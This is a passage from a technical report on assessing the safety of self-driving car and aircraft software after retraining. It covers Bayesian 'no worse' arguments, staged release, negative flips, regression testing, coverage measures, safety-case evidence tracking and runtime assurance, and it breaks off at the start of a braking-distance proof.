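If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the old version's miles count in full. If the assessor is only 99% sure, the worst prior gives an 89% chance that both versions just meet the goal, a 10% chance that both fall just short of the human standard, and a 1% chance that the old version is almost perfect while the new one falls just short. The old version's clean record makes it less likely that both fall short. It doesn't make the 1% case less likely, because an almost perfect version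 would have had a clean record anyway. Only the new version's own miles can do that.

If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more than twice the mileage that was enough for the old one. The assessor's 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied only to the old version, and the belief that the new one is probably no worse is weaker. By the same formula, this belief has to be at least about 96% before any record of the old version, however long, could make road tests of the new one unnecessary.

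Past a certain point, a longer clean record for the old version increases the mileage required of the new one, and that requirement grows without limit. After billions of clean miles, the most plausible explanation left is that the old version is almost perfect, and the worst prior includes a small chance that an almost perfect old version goes together with an inadequate new one. The assessor's stated beliefs allow this connection. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience doesn't support it, but an assessor who wants to exclude it needs evidence for a further belief.

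### How much operation the argument saves

Littlewood and colleagues studied systems that act only on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as 11%. The worst case falls to 0.104% after 1,000 failure-free demands and to 0.1% after 10,000. Further tests don't lower it, because the assessor's only bound for the old system is 0.1%, and being no worse than the old system doesn't imply being better than 0.1%. The worst case can fall further if the assessor sees some chance that both systems are perfect. That is conceivable for simple shutdown logic but much less so for a neural network.

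They also warned that using the old system's distribution of possible failure probabilities as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be no worse. In another of their examples, the old system's expected failure probability is about one in 1,000. After 100,000 failure-free demands on the new system, this prior gives an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million, while the worst case compatible with the same beliefs is 26 in a million. The two differ because an improvement may have turned a very bad system into a moderately bad one, which takes many more failure-free tests to rule out.

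Salako and colleagues assumed 90% confidence that each version meets the engineering goal. If the death rate is rounded to one per 100 million miles for human drivers and a hundredth of that for the goal, a version assessed alone needs 75.5 million failure-free miles. If the old version has already driven that far and the assessor is 95% confident that the new one is no worse, their formula gives about 51 million miles for the new version, a third less. In the best case, the old version has driven 460 million miles and the new one needs about 17 million.

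The argument doesn't help if the assessor is less confident that the new version is no worse than the old one than that it meets the safety goal, here 90%. Whether the confidence in improvement is 60% or 85%, the new version needs at least 87 million miles of driving, however far the old version has driven. A version assessed alone needs only 75.5 million. The requirement rises because the most pessimistic prior consistent with the assessor's beliefs can pair a good new version with a terrible old one. The old version's clean record rules out such pairs, which removes some of the probability that the new version is good.

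### Evidence for improvement, and why retraining provides little

The argument then depends on what could justify 95% or 99% confidence that a new version is no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues list several kinds of evidence. A developer may have built a replacement to the same specification with methods known to produce fewer mistakes. Engineers may have removed known defects and changed nothing else. Or the same system may have moved from a demanding environment to an easier one. Some doubt remains in each case, and its size should be estimated from past experience. For removed defects, that means how often fixes to comparable systems have made them less reliable.

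Retraining most resembles fixing defects, since developers often retrain to improve how the controller handles situations it handled badly. But unlike a repair to conventional software, retraining can change the controller's behaviour in any situation. Evidence that past retrainings rarely made the vehicle more dangerous is also hard to get. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need about 300 earlier retrainings, none of which had made the vehicle more dangerous, to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred do. To show this for fatal accidents, the developer would need hundreds of millions of miles of driving from each of those 300 versions.

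The belief that the new version is no worse must also apply to the whole car with its monitor active, because the miles in these calculations are driven by the whole car. Developers usually have evidence about the controller, such as fewer mistakes on test data or fewer hazardous situations in simulation, but this does not establish that the whole car is no worse. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulator, the last version of the controller was the safest on its own, yet the car with the monitor probably crashed more often than it had with an earlier version. An assessor who had entered "99% confident that it is no worse" because the controller had improved would have carried over the old record on a premise that was probably false.

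Zhao and colleagues considered an argument for treating a car's accident rate as constant while its learned parts evolve. The argument is that a monitor without learned parts keeps the overall rate far below that of the learned parts alone. They accepted this only as a first approximation, because a changed controller produces a different set of failures for the monitor to detect. For a thoroughly retrained component, they assumed that the accident rate changes.

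When a monitor is added to an unchanged controller, the new system can fail only in situations where the controller fails and the monitor doesn't help. The old system would fail in all of these situations too, so the new system's probability of failure cannot be higher, whatever the old one was. The assessor can conclude this without knowing which situations cause failures or how likely they are. Salako and colleagues consider very high confidence justified here, with a small doubt because added safety equipment has, in rare cases, made a system worse. In a car, most of that doubt would concern false alarms that cause accidents.

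Retraining with an unchanged monitor gives no such guarantee. The new controller can fail in situations that the old one handled, and if the monitor misses some of these, the car has accidents that were not in U.

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads in California must report *disengagements*, the occasions on which the human test driver takes over. These have tended to become less frequent as the technology has matured. Zhao and colleagues found such trends useful for planning tests but unsuitable for the safety claims a developer might base on them. Disengagements include needless interventions and leave out dangers that nobody noticed, and as the software improves, drivers may pay less attention and intervene less often when they should. An update can also make the car worse even if the general trend is towards improvement. The forecast that matters for safety is the one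 made just after the latest change, and if that change has made the car much worse, the forecast will stay wrong until the next failure reveals the problem. Extrapolation might be sound if developers could show that each retraining improves the vehicle, but Zhao and colleagues described such an argument as "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible".

### Increasing exposure as evidence accumulates

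If developers cannot prove a very low accident rate before release, they can limit how much harm is possible while they know little. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out a statistical basis for this in 2022 under the name "confidence bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes it as a staged release in which conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower bound on the probability that the next stretch of operation will be free of failures. The bound rises as safe operation accumulates.

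A formula in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives the worst-case chance that a system will operate without failure, given its record so far. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system will never fail and has no opinion about its failure rate if it can fail. Before the system has driven at all, the worst-case chance that it will cover any given distance without failure is 90%. After a fleet has driven a million miles without a failure, that chance rises to 99.6% for the next 100,000 miles, 97.4% for the next million and 92.7% for the next ten million.

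These figures depend almost entirely on the ratio of future to past miles. A clean record of a million miles is good evidence about the next 100,000, but poor evidence about the next ten million, in which a problem too rare to have shown up yet has plenty of time to appear. A developer who doubles the total mileage at each stage accepts a worst-case risk of 2.6% per stage, and the risk over all stages together still cannot exceed the initial 10%. (Confidence that a learned controller will never fail is hard to justify, but the figures hardly change if "never" means "so rarely that it doesn't matter over the distances considered".)

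A newly retrained version has driven no miles. If the assessor is again 90% confident and can't justify a belief that the new version is no worse, the worst case is back at 90%, and installing it in the whole fleet exposes everyone to that risk at once. This is the statistical argument for starting with a small deployment after each retraining, though developers also have practical reasons for releasing updates gradually. Two papers by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, from 2022 and 2024, extend the calculations to include the old version's record. The 2024 paper shows that this record can strengthen a claim about a new version with little operation of its own, provided the assessor has some prior confidence that the system is free of faults.

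### Restarting the count after a failure

Developers often retrain because something has gone wrong. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is then more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the test from zero with the corrected version. Restarting discards the evidence of the failure along with the rest of the old record.

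Salako and Muhammad reproduce figures for software that must have a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor initially considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, the software needs 4,602 demands without a failure. If it fails once, the total rises to 9,229. If that failure comes at demand 1,000, a developer who restarts the count needs 4,602 more demands, while one who keeps the record needs 8,229. Keeping the record takes longer whenever the failure occurs within the first 4,602 demands.

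The 2025 paper then replaces this complete prior with a partial one. The assessor states only the probabilities that the chance of failure per demand is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000, using values from the same even distribution. In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, the required testing is 46,861 demands without a failure, 52,320 with one failure or 75,760 with two. The even distribution, which seemed to express ignorance, had reduced the required testing to about a tenth of what these three probabilities alone can justify.

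One fatal accident can greatly increase the mileage needed to support a car's safety claim. In Zhao and colleagues' example, an assessor who wants to show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles needs about 186 million miles if there are no deaths and 3.9 billion if there is one. After a death, the 90% probability in the worst-case prior shifts from cars that just meet the goal to cars that are almost perfect. Such cars would hardly ever have a fatal accident, so the accident is strong evidence against the car meeting the goal.

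### What the operating record has to contain

Salako and Muhammad (2026) study records that show how often a monitor failed but not how. They treat the monitor as a program that repeatedly decides whether to allow the controller's plan or intervene, so it can fail either by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly.

Finding out which kind of failure occurred takes work. If the monitor allowed the plan, the outcome may show whether that was right, but if it intervened, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A safe stop doesn't show that the car needed to stop. Someone has to reconstruct the alternative from data recorded before the intervention, as Terrosi and colleagues did by replaying their simulations. The answer then depends on the model used.

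Until the monitor fails, it makes no difference whether the log can identify types of failure. In an example with a 90% prior belief that the monitor met a very strict accuracy target, the required number of failure-free decisions was the same with coarse and detailed logs. After a single failure, a limited number of further successes restored the assessor's 95% confidence if the log was coarse. If the log identified the failure as, say, a needless intervention, confidence fell to zero and no number of further successes could restore it.

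This happens because the assessor had stated a belief only about the total failure rate. That belief allows a worst-case prior under which any monitor good enough to meet the target never intervenes needlessly, and its rare failures are all missed dangers. Under that prior, one needless intervention rules out every monitor that meets the target. If the log records only "one failure", those monitors are not ruled out, because the failure could have been a missed danger.

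Confidence can recover if the assessor has reason to believe that even a good monitor makes both kinds of mistake at some minimum rate, which the study set at one in 10¹⁵ decisions. But if the monitor failed after roughly 900 billion correct decisions, it needed about 10 trillion more to restore confidence, around a thousand times the number calculated from the coarse log. Salako and Muhammad present their targets as illustrations and don't derive them from accident rates, so the contrast between the two logs matters more than the absolute numbers.

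If the log doesn't show the type of each failure, assessors can make a conservative estimate by repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and taking the lowest confidence. With two failures, the possible combinations are two missed dangers, two needless interventions, or one of each.

The study's results apply only between significant updates, which Salako and Muhammad say include further training and a changed decision threshold. Using a record from before such an update to assess the new version requires an additional model of the change, such as the "no worse" calculations. They note that a log can in principle record the software version and driving conditions for every decision, but that such detailed logging may not always be practicable. Retraining the controller can also change how often the monitor makes each kind of mistake, even if the monitor is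 unchanged, because the monitor judges the controller's plans. A log that identifies only the monitor's version would therefore mix decisions made under different controllers, and nobody could separate them later.

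## Testing a new version against the old one

Developers cannot wait for millions of kilometres of operation before every release, so they first run the new version through the same tests as the old one and compare the results, as part of *revalidation*. These tests can reveal a serious mistake within hours or days. But a better average can hide new failures, and many of the usual tests don't include the monitor.

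### The steps of revalidation

Testing a new version starts with identifying what changed: the training data, the network's design, the sensors, the monitor's settings, or several of these. Engineers also trace where the changed component sends its outputs, because an unchanged part can behave differently when its inputs change. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied cars in which a perception network passes a long list of numbers to a second network that decides how to drive. If developers retrain only the perception network, the same street produces different numbers, and the driving network may respond wrongly to them. The researchers added a small layer that converts the new numbers into the kind the driving network was trained to use. In their hardest test, the car kept over 91% of its original driving score, and adapting it took 0.91 hours instead of 22.18.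 Engineers would still have to find out which situations account for the loss.

For regression testing, developers keep a fixed set of scenarios, each with a criterion for passing. If the old version passed a scenario and the new one fails it, the new version has probably lost an ability. The set cannot reveal problems outside it, and it becomes less informative if developers keep retraining until every scenario passes. It can also be too small to detect rare regressions. If the new version passes 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from those the old version could handle, developers can be 95% confident, by the 3/*n* rule, that fewer than 0.3% of such scenarios have regressed. A fleet that meets a million of them in a year could still fail in up to 3,000.

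Scenarios the developers have not used before can reveal new kinds of failure and show whether they have tuned the controller to the frozen set. Some developers generate these scenarios with a learned simulator, a network that predicts how a scene will continue. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the quality of such tests is limited by how independent the simulator is from the system under test and how much of the operating domain it covers. If the simulator and the controller learned from the same recordings, both may lack the same rare events.

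Developers can also replay recorded drives. In *open-loop* replay, the new version only computes what it would do, and the developers compare this with what the human driver did. In *closed-loop* replay, the simulated car carries out the new version's decisions, which affect what happens next. To measure monitor coverage, developers need closed-loop runs without the monitor and then with it, as in Terrosi and colleagues' paired replays.

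The new version can then run in real cars without controlling them, while the old version drives. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, call this *shadow mode* and use it to collect evidence about learned components in the field. It can show whether the new version recognises pedestrians in real fog and where the two versions disagree, but not where the new version's own decisions would have led. For example, if the new version would have followed a lorry more closely, the test can't show whether the monitor could have coped, because the old version kept its usual distance. Any hazardous situations in shadow mode come from the old version's hazard mix.

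A staged release is the only test that combines the new controller, the monitor and real traffic. A few cars get the new version first, and more follow as its record grows. Frequent problems appear quickly, but a fatal one that arises once in 100 million kilometres will almost certainly not appear in the first stage. If something goes wrong, developers can *roll back* by reinstalling the old version and restoring any monitor settings they changed for the new one. This limits further harm, though Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that restoring the software doesn't repair a damaged object.

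### Failures hidden by a better average

Retraining usually corrects some mistakes and introduces others. A test case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is a *negative flip*, and the reverse is a *positive flip*. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines

negative flip rate = negative flips ÷ all test cases

Suppose two versions of a controller drive the same 1,000 scenarios without a monitor:

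| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 870 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 50 | 50 |

The number of failures falls from 100 to 80, and the negative flip rate is 3%. This rate can never exceed the new version's error rate, so it is always small for an accurate model, even when many of its failures are new. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides it by that error rate and calls the result the *negative flip impact*. Here it is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%, which means that more than a third of the new version's failures would not have happened without the update.

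Suppose a monitor averted the accident in 90 of the old version's 100 failures, including 45 of the 50 that remain in the new version. If it can avert the accident in only 15 of the 30 new failures, the new version has 5 + 15 = 20 accidents, twice as many as before, even though total failures fell from 100 to 80. A developer who compares only the failure totals would approve the release. Listing the 30 new failures, or negative flips, would show which scenarios to rerun with the monitor first.

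Negative flips can occur even when the data does not change. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) cites earlier findings that two models can disagree in this way in a significant number of cases even if they differ only in the random numbers used to start training. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) also reports a high negative flip rate in the more usual case, in which developers add new data to the old and train again on everything. An ordinary test can fail to detect a regression. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which a model still classifies an image correctly but has become easier to fool with a small alteration.

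*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises ways to reduce negative flips. Developers can train the new model partly to imitate the old one's outputs, combine several models, or set a limit on the flip rate during training. They can also keep the old model and choose between the two predictions case by case. None of these methods guarantees that there will be no flips outside the available data. Even without flips, the monitor could perform worse if the new model's remaining mistakes were harder to detect, as in Popov and Strigini's sine example.

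*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs that predict which cases will flip when a language model is updated, and found that their usefulness depends mainly on the task. It also mentions that flips are hard to count when a model's answers vary from run to run, because a single pair of answers may differ by chance, so some researchers prefer to sample each model repeatedly. The same caution applies to any driving simulation with random traffic.

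### Measured regressions in driving

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, counted regressions in *planners*, the networks that choose a car's path once perception has located the other road users. They used two trained planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, to represent versions in service. They updated each on seven groups of recorded real-world driving scenes, one group after another, then tested the result in 56 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds. To pass, the car had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area, obey the direction of travel and make some progress.

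The original PlanTF passed 32 of the 56 scenarios. Across 12 update runs using four training methods, the updated planners failed 146 (38%) of the 384 scenario runs on scenarios the original had passed. They passed 56 of the 288 on scenarios the original had failed. The following table lists the scenarios lost and gained in each method's main run.

| Update method | PlanTF, lost / gained | Diffusion Planner, lost / gained |
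|---|---|---|
| Retrain all parameters | 19 / 4 | 14 / 3 |
| Train only small added layers | 12 / 4 | 28 / 2 |
| Same, with stored examples from earlier groups | 9 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Same, with updates restricted to protect earlier groups | 9 / 3 | 1 / 3 |

The 28 losses came almost entirely from one group of scenes, labelled "stationary", which was last in that run. When the same group appeared earlier, the next update largely undid the damage. If the developers had released a version before that next update, they would have put a badly broken planner on the road, and a test of its successor a few weeks later might not have shown anything unusual. Replaying 512 stored examples from each earlier group prevented the collapse, except when "stationary" was the first group and there was nothing to replay.

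These rates are probably higher than they would be at a company that retrains on all its data at once. When Li and colleagues trained PlanTF on all seven groups together, its driving score was 0.480, compared with 0.258 after training on them in sequence. The original planner still did better, at 0.528. A planner that fails 24 of 56 scenarios to begin with is also far from a commercial one. The more general finding is that many individual results can change while the average stays fairly steady. A single PlanTF update changed the result from pass to fail, or from fail to pass, in 26% to 29% of scenarios outside the group it was training on, while the overall pass rate moved by 0.6 to 6 percentage points.

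Some regressions after an update are due to chance. Two training runs with the same method but different random seeds produced different outcomes in 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. Li and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the number of regressions after an update with the number produced by changing the seed alone. For a safety assessment, this comparison only helps explain the regressions, since a collision with a pedestrian is just as harmful when the regression is due to chance.

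The study also compared open-loop and closed-loop tests. The open-loop score was the average distance in metres between the planner's path and the human driver's. Of the 12 PlanTF updates, 6 improved this score, but all 6 drove worse than the original in closed-loop simulation, although for some the difference was within the margin of error. Open-loop tests did detect the collapses of Diffusion Planner, so they are useful as a quick first check, but not as a reason to approve a release.

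The choice of reference version matters as much. In one PlanTF run, the last update raised the driving score by 0.179 over the previous version but left it 0.150 below the original. Terrosi and colleagues' fifth checkpoint was likewise better than their fourth but probably worse than their second. Developers should therefore compare each candidate with the version in service, and perhaps also with the best earlier one.

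With 56 scenarios, Li and colleagues could reliably detect only large changes in PlanTF's driving score, of about 0.17 or more. They calculated that detecting a gain of 0.05 would take about 90 scenarios in each of the seven groups, or 630 in all. Neither planner had a safety monitor, so the study cannot show how many of the new failures a monitor would have caught.

### Neuron, scenario and domain coverage

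Developers may miss regressions if a test set is too small or too uniform, so they want to measure how complete it is. For neural networks, researchers first proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates. Later versions count patterns of activity within a layer, or measure how one layer's units affect the next.

*The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* (Ashmore and Banks, 2021) examines whether test coverage can do for neural networks what branch coverage does for conventional software. If conventional software passes every test but part of the code never runs, engineers know that they have left out a requirement, written unnecessary code or forgotten a test, and they can find out which. They can do this because they have a complete set of requirements, can break them down to the level of individual pieces of code, and know what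 each piece is for. None of this holds for a neural network. If a unit stays inactive in every test, engineers cannot tell which requirement the tests have neglected, and the unit may not matter at all.

Ashmore and Banks still saw uses for coverage measures, such as generating inputs to extend the training data, comparing training and test data by the activity they produce in the network, and flagging unusual activity during operation. Retraining adds a further problem, because a unit that responded to wheels in the old network may respond to shadows in the new one. The developers can recalculate neuron coverage for the same images, but if it falls from 100% to 90%, they learn little about whether the test set has become less adequate.

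*Scenario coverage* counts types of traffic situation, such as merging or turning across oncoming traffic. *Coverage of the operational design domain* counts combinations of conditions, such as rain at night on a motorway. Both are easier to interpret than neuron coverage, and they don't depend on the network's parameters. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten conditions with four possible values each produce 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million. Testers often settle for covering every pair of values, which takes only a few dozen well-chosen scenarios. A test set can score 100% on pairs and still leave most combinations of three untested, such as a cyclist, a low sun and a wet road.

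Labels can also mislead. In five of the seven scenario groups in *ContinualDrive*, fewer than 5% of the training samples were of the type the group was named after. In the group labelled passenger pick-up and drop-off, the training data contained only scenes in car parks, while the test scenarios mostly showed actual pick-ups and drop-offs, yet a checklist based on labels would have marked both sets as covering that type.

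Even accurately measured test coverage of 100% is weak evidence of monitor coverage, because only hazardous situations test the monitor's ability to avert an accident. Suppose 1,000 scenarios cover every listed combination, the controller handles 990 of them safely, and the monitor averts an accident in nine of the other ten. Test coverage is 100%, but the 90% estimate of monitor coverage rests on only ten cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. With a better controller, fewer scenarios would test the monitor, and the estimate would be even less certain at the same test coverage.

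### Test sets built from old failures

To get more hazardous situations, developers collect the scenarios in which earlier versions failed. This library helps them check whether retraining fixed the intended failures, but as a safety test it is biased in favour of the new version. The old version failed every scenario in the library, so the new version can only do as well or better, and the test cannot reveal negative flips, which are scenarios the old version passed and the new one fails.

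The earlier example with two hazard classes shows how large the error can be. Per million kilometres, version 1 got into 90 situations of class A, of which the monitor misses 5%, and 10 of class B, of which it misses 80%. Suppose the developers build a test library from all 100 situations and run version 2 through it. Version 2 handles 70 of the class A scenarios but fails the other 20 and all 10 of class B. With the monitor on, the developers would count 20 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.8 = 9 accidents, down from 12.5 for version 1, and conclude that the car had become safer.

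On the road, version 2 gets into 20 class B situations, not 10. The extra ones arise where version 1 drove without trouble, so nobody put them in the library. They cause 8 more accidents, for a total of 17. To find them, the developers would have had to include scenarios that version 1 passed, chosen in proportion to how often they occur or, better, with extra weight on the kinds of situation the monitor handles badly. Li and colleagues also kept one group of *ContinualDrive* scenarios out of all the updates and used it only for testing. Diffusion Planner's open-loop error on this group rose from 4.7 to over 7 metres, even with the two methods that best preserved its performance on the groups it had trained on.

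### From a model's score to an aircraft's risk

Suppose the new version detects objects in 91% of test images instead of 90%. Whether the system has become safer depends on how it uses those detections. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) examines this question for an aircraft that taxis towards a "no entry" sign. A neural network checks camera images for the sign, and the system alerts the pilots if they have not noticed it. The pilots act as the controller, and the alerting system is the monitor.

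Pai's calculation starts with the aircraft's safety assessment, which treats a faulty alert as a minor event that may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers divide this allowance among the parts that could cause a faulty alert. They allot 4 in 10,000 flights to missed signs. A flight averages two signs, so the allowance for each taxi operation is half that, or 2 in 10,000.

As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network processes 12 images, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of missing the sign is

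P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires *p* to be at most 0.1, which gives about 5 in 100,000. So an aircraft can meet a strict safety target with a network that is wrong on every tenth image.

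After retraining, a drop in detection that a developer might consider modest can greatly increase the number of missed signs. If *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.15, detection falls from 90% to 85%, and the formula gives 6.7 missed signs in 10,000. That is more than three times the limit and about 13 times as many as before.

The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent from one image to the next. The 12 images show the same sign from slightly different distances, so if the network misses it once, it will probably miss it again. In the extreme case, a network could detect nine signs out of ten in every image and never detect the tenth, perhaps because it is dirty or half in shadow. That network would meet the requirement of at most 0.1 misses per image, but the aircraft would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the allowed rate. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and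 argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements but not for verifying them. Engineers would therefore have to test the limit of 2 in 10,000 directly, on realistic sequences. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes 15,000 approaches without a missed sign, and engineers would have to repeat them after retraining unless they could justify using the old results.

Testing the per-image rate is easier but still takes a lot of work. Pai calculated that engineers need 26,393 independent images to have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the measured rate is off by more than 0.012. Consecutive video frames would not count as independent. The formula is deliberately pessimistic, and Pai notes that other methods could require fewer images. His calculation leaves out false alarms, which he plans to add.

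### Performance that depends on the situation

The probability *p* is itself an average over weather, light and everything else that affects a camera. Herd and colleagues designed CUBICS to take such averages apart. It divides the operational design domain into situations, such as "rainy and night", and keeps a separate count of successes and failures for each. The estimate for a situation is

estimated success rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (observations + 2)

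and the uncertainty is 2 ÷ (observations + 2). With no observations, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty 1. If the system is unsure which situation it is in, it splits the observation, adding for example 0.8 of a failure to one situation and 0.2 to another.

Herd and colleagues tested this using a YOLOv12 object detector on a large collection of road images. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%.

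| Situation | People in images | Found | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% | 0.083 |

The 65% average barely reflects the detector's performance in fog, because fewer than one in a thousand of the people appeared in it. CUBICS can also combine the situations into an overall estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs. For these images, that estimate was again 65%, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the simple average, because it accounts for how little is known about the rare situations. In a harbour town where one person in ten appears in fog at dawn or dusk, the same detector would find only about 61% of people overall.

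Herd and colleagues did not study retraining, but their method would be useful for it because it counts how often a condition such as fog occurs separately from how often the detector succeeds in it. The frequency of fog does not depend on the detector, so developers can keep those figures for the new version. They have to collect the success rates again, which will not tell them much about rare conditions. With 5 of 22 people found in fog, the true rate could be between about 8% and 45%, so the new version could have become much better or much worse without the data showing it. The method also needs correct labels. To test the effect of wrong ones, the researchers moved some of the clear-day results into the fog count. This made the estimate for fog too optimistic, and with so few real observations, even a small share of wrong labels had a visible effect.

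These estimates describe how often the detector misses a person, not how often the car has an accident. To estimate monitor coverage, developers would have to weight each driving condition by its share of hazardous situations instead of its share of driving time, as in the earlier motorway and city example. Fog would then probably count for much more.

### Reopening the safety case

These results all go into the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. When developers retrain a component, they have to decide which parts of that argument to re-examine. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, states the general rule that developers cannot presume evidence from one configuration is still valid after a material change.

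AMLAS ("Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems") is a widely used method for building the safety argument. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system's safety, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument, and later stages use the outputs of earlier ones. If the model fails a requirement during verification, the developers may have to go back as far as the data management stage.

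*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to controllers that learn by trial and error, and lists the inputs and outputs of each stage. Developers can use this list to trace the effects of retraining. The trained model is an input to verification and deployment, so the verification results, integration tests and log of erroneous behaviour may no longer apply to a new model. The requirements can stay the same if the operating conditions and the system's design have not changed. If the developers also changed the training data, they have to return to the data stage.

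A controller that learns by trial and error has no fixed data set to check. Instead, the developers write plans for training and for their own tests, and a separate team prepares a verification plan. The requirements apply to whole journeys, because people can rarely say whether a single steering command was right. In an example from Imrie and colleagues, a small delivery vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions before its energy runs out, and must not spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. Because the verification team cannot rescore stored outputs against labels, the vehicle has to drive the missions again after retraining.

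The safety case templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include one for systems that change. It divides the argument into three claims: the agreed changes are adequate, the developers have implemented and deployed them correctly, and the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. For each claim, engineers look for *defeaters*, reasons why it might not hold. Some defeaters are evidence that the claim is false, while others only remove the grounds for believing it. Retraining the controller after measuring the monitor's coverage is a defeater of the second type, because coverage may still be 95%, but the old measurement no longer shows that it is.

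In a large safety case, people may forget to look for such defeaters. Two 2026 works on software agents propose tracking them automatically. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) recommends tying every piece of evidence to the version it came from and recording what it depends on. When something changes, the system invalidates whatever depends on it, then rechecks only those parts. Without such records, old evidence can look current, or developers have to recheck everything. The work notes that there is too little experience so far to settle on one mechanism.

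*Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (2026) gives a concrete version for programs that test mobile apps. A stored finding about an app becomes "suspect" when the app's version changes. The tester may use it only after checking it against the current screen. If the check succeeds, the finding is "confirmed" again, and if it fails after at most two retries, the finding is "stale". These are rules on paper so far, since the published software has not been shown to enforce them. Neither proposal deals with safety monitors, but the idea carries over. For a car whose developers retrain only the controller, the records might look like this:

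| Evidence | Depends on | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic coverage of the computer | Hardware and its built-in checks | Valid |
| Proof of the monitor's braking logic | Monitor software and specification | Valid |
| Frequency of fog | Roads and seasons | Valid |
| Rate of hazardous situations | Controller, operational design domain | Suspect |
| Monitor coverage | Controller, monitor, operational design domain | Suspect |

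Developers are most likely to get the last row wrong. They may file the coverage figure under the monitor, which hasn't changed. Unless someone has listed the controller as one of the figure's dependencies, the system will still treat the figure as valid after the controller is retrained.

A quick recheck of the monitor would not be enough. Suppose coverage has fallen from 95% to 90%, so that twice as many hazardous situations end in accidents. If the developers rerun 20 hazardous situations and accept the old figure when the monitor misses at most one, they will accept it 39% of the time. To detect this fall 80% of the time, with no more than a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that coverage has dropped, they would need close to 200 hazardous situations that the new version itself produced.

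## Mathematical guarantees that survive an update

Collecting 200 hazardous situations after every retraining is slow and expensive, so developers would prefer an argument that makes the new measurement unnecessary. Researchers have tried two approaches. One is to prove that the monitor keeps the vehicle safe whatever its controller does. The other is to restrict retraining so that the new version keeps a property developers have already established for the old one.

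### A verified switch and a simple backup

In *runtime assurance*, engineers base the safety proof on the monitor. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a vehicle with a primary controller, which may be too complex to verify, and a mechanism that overrides the controller's commands when they would make the vehicle unsafe. In the *Simplex architecture*, this mechanism is a switch that hands control to a simple, verified backup controller. Other designs change the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires.

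The switch has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the *constraint set*, the states in which the vehicle is not currently breaking a safety rule, from the smaller *safe set*, the states from which it can go on obeying the rules indefinitely. In their example, a car travelling at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time.

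*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a rule for switching between the controller and a backup. The monitor predicts the vehicle's next state under the controller's command. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the backup's command.

### The proof for a braking car

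Suppose a car is driving straight towards a wall, and its backup controller does nothing but brake at *b* = 5 metres per second squared. At speed *v*, the car needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop, so it is in the safe set if its distance *d* from the wall satisfies

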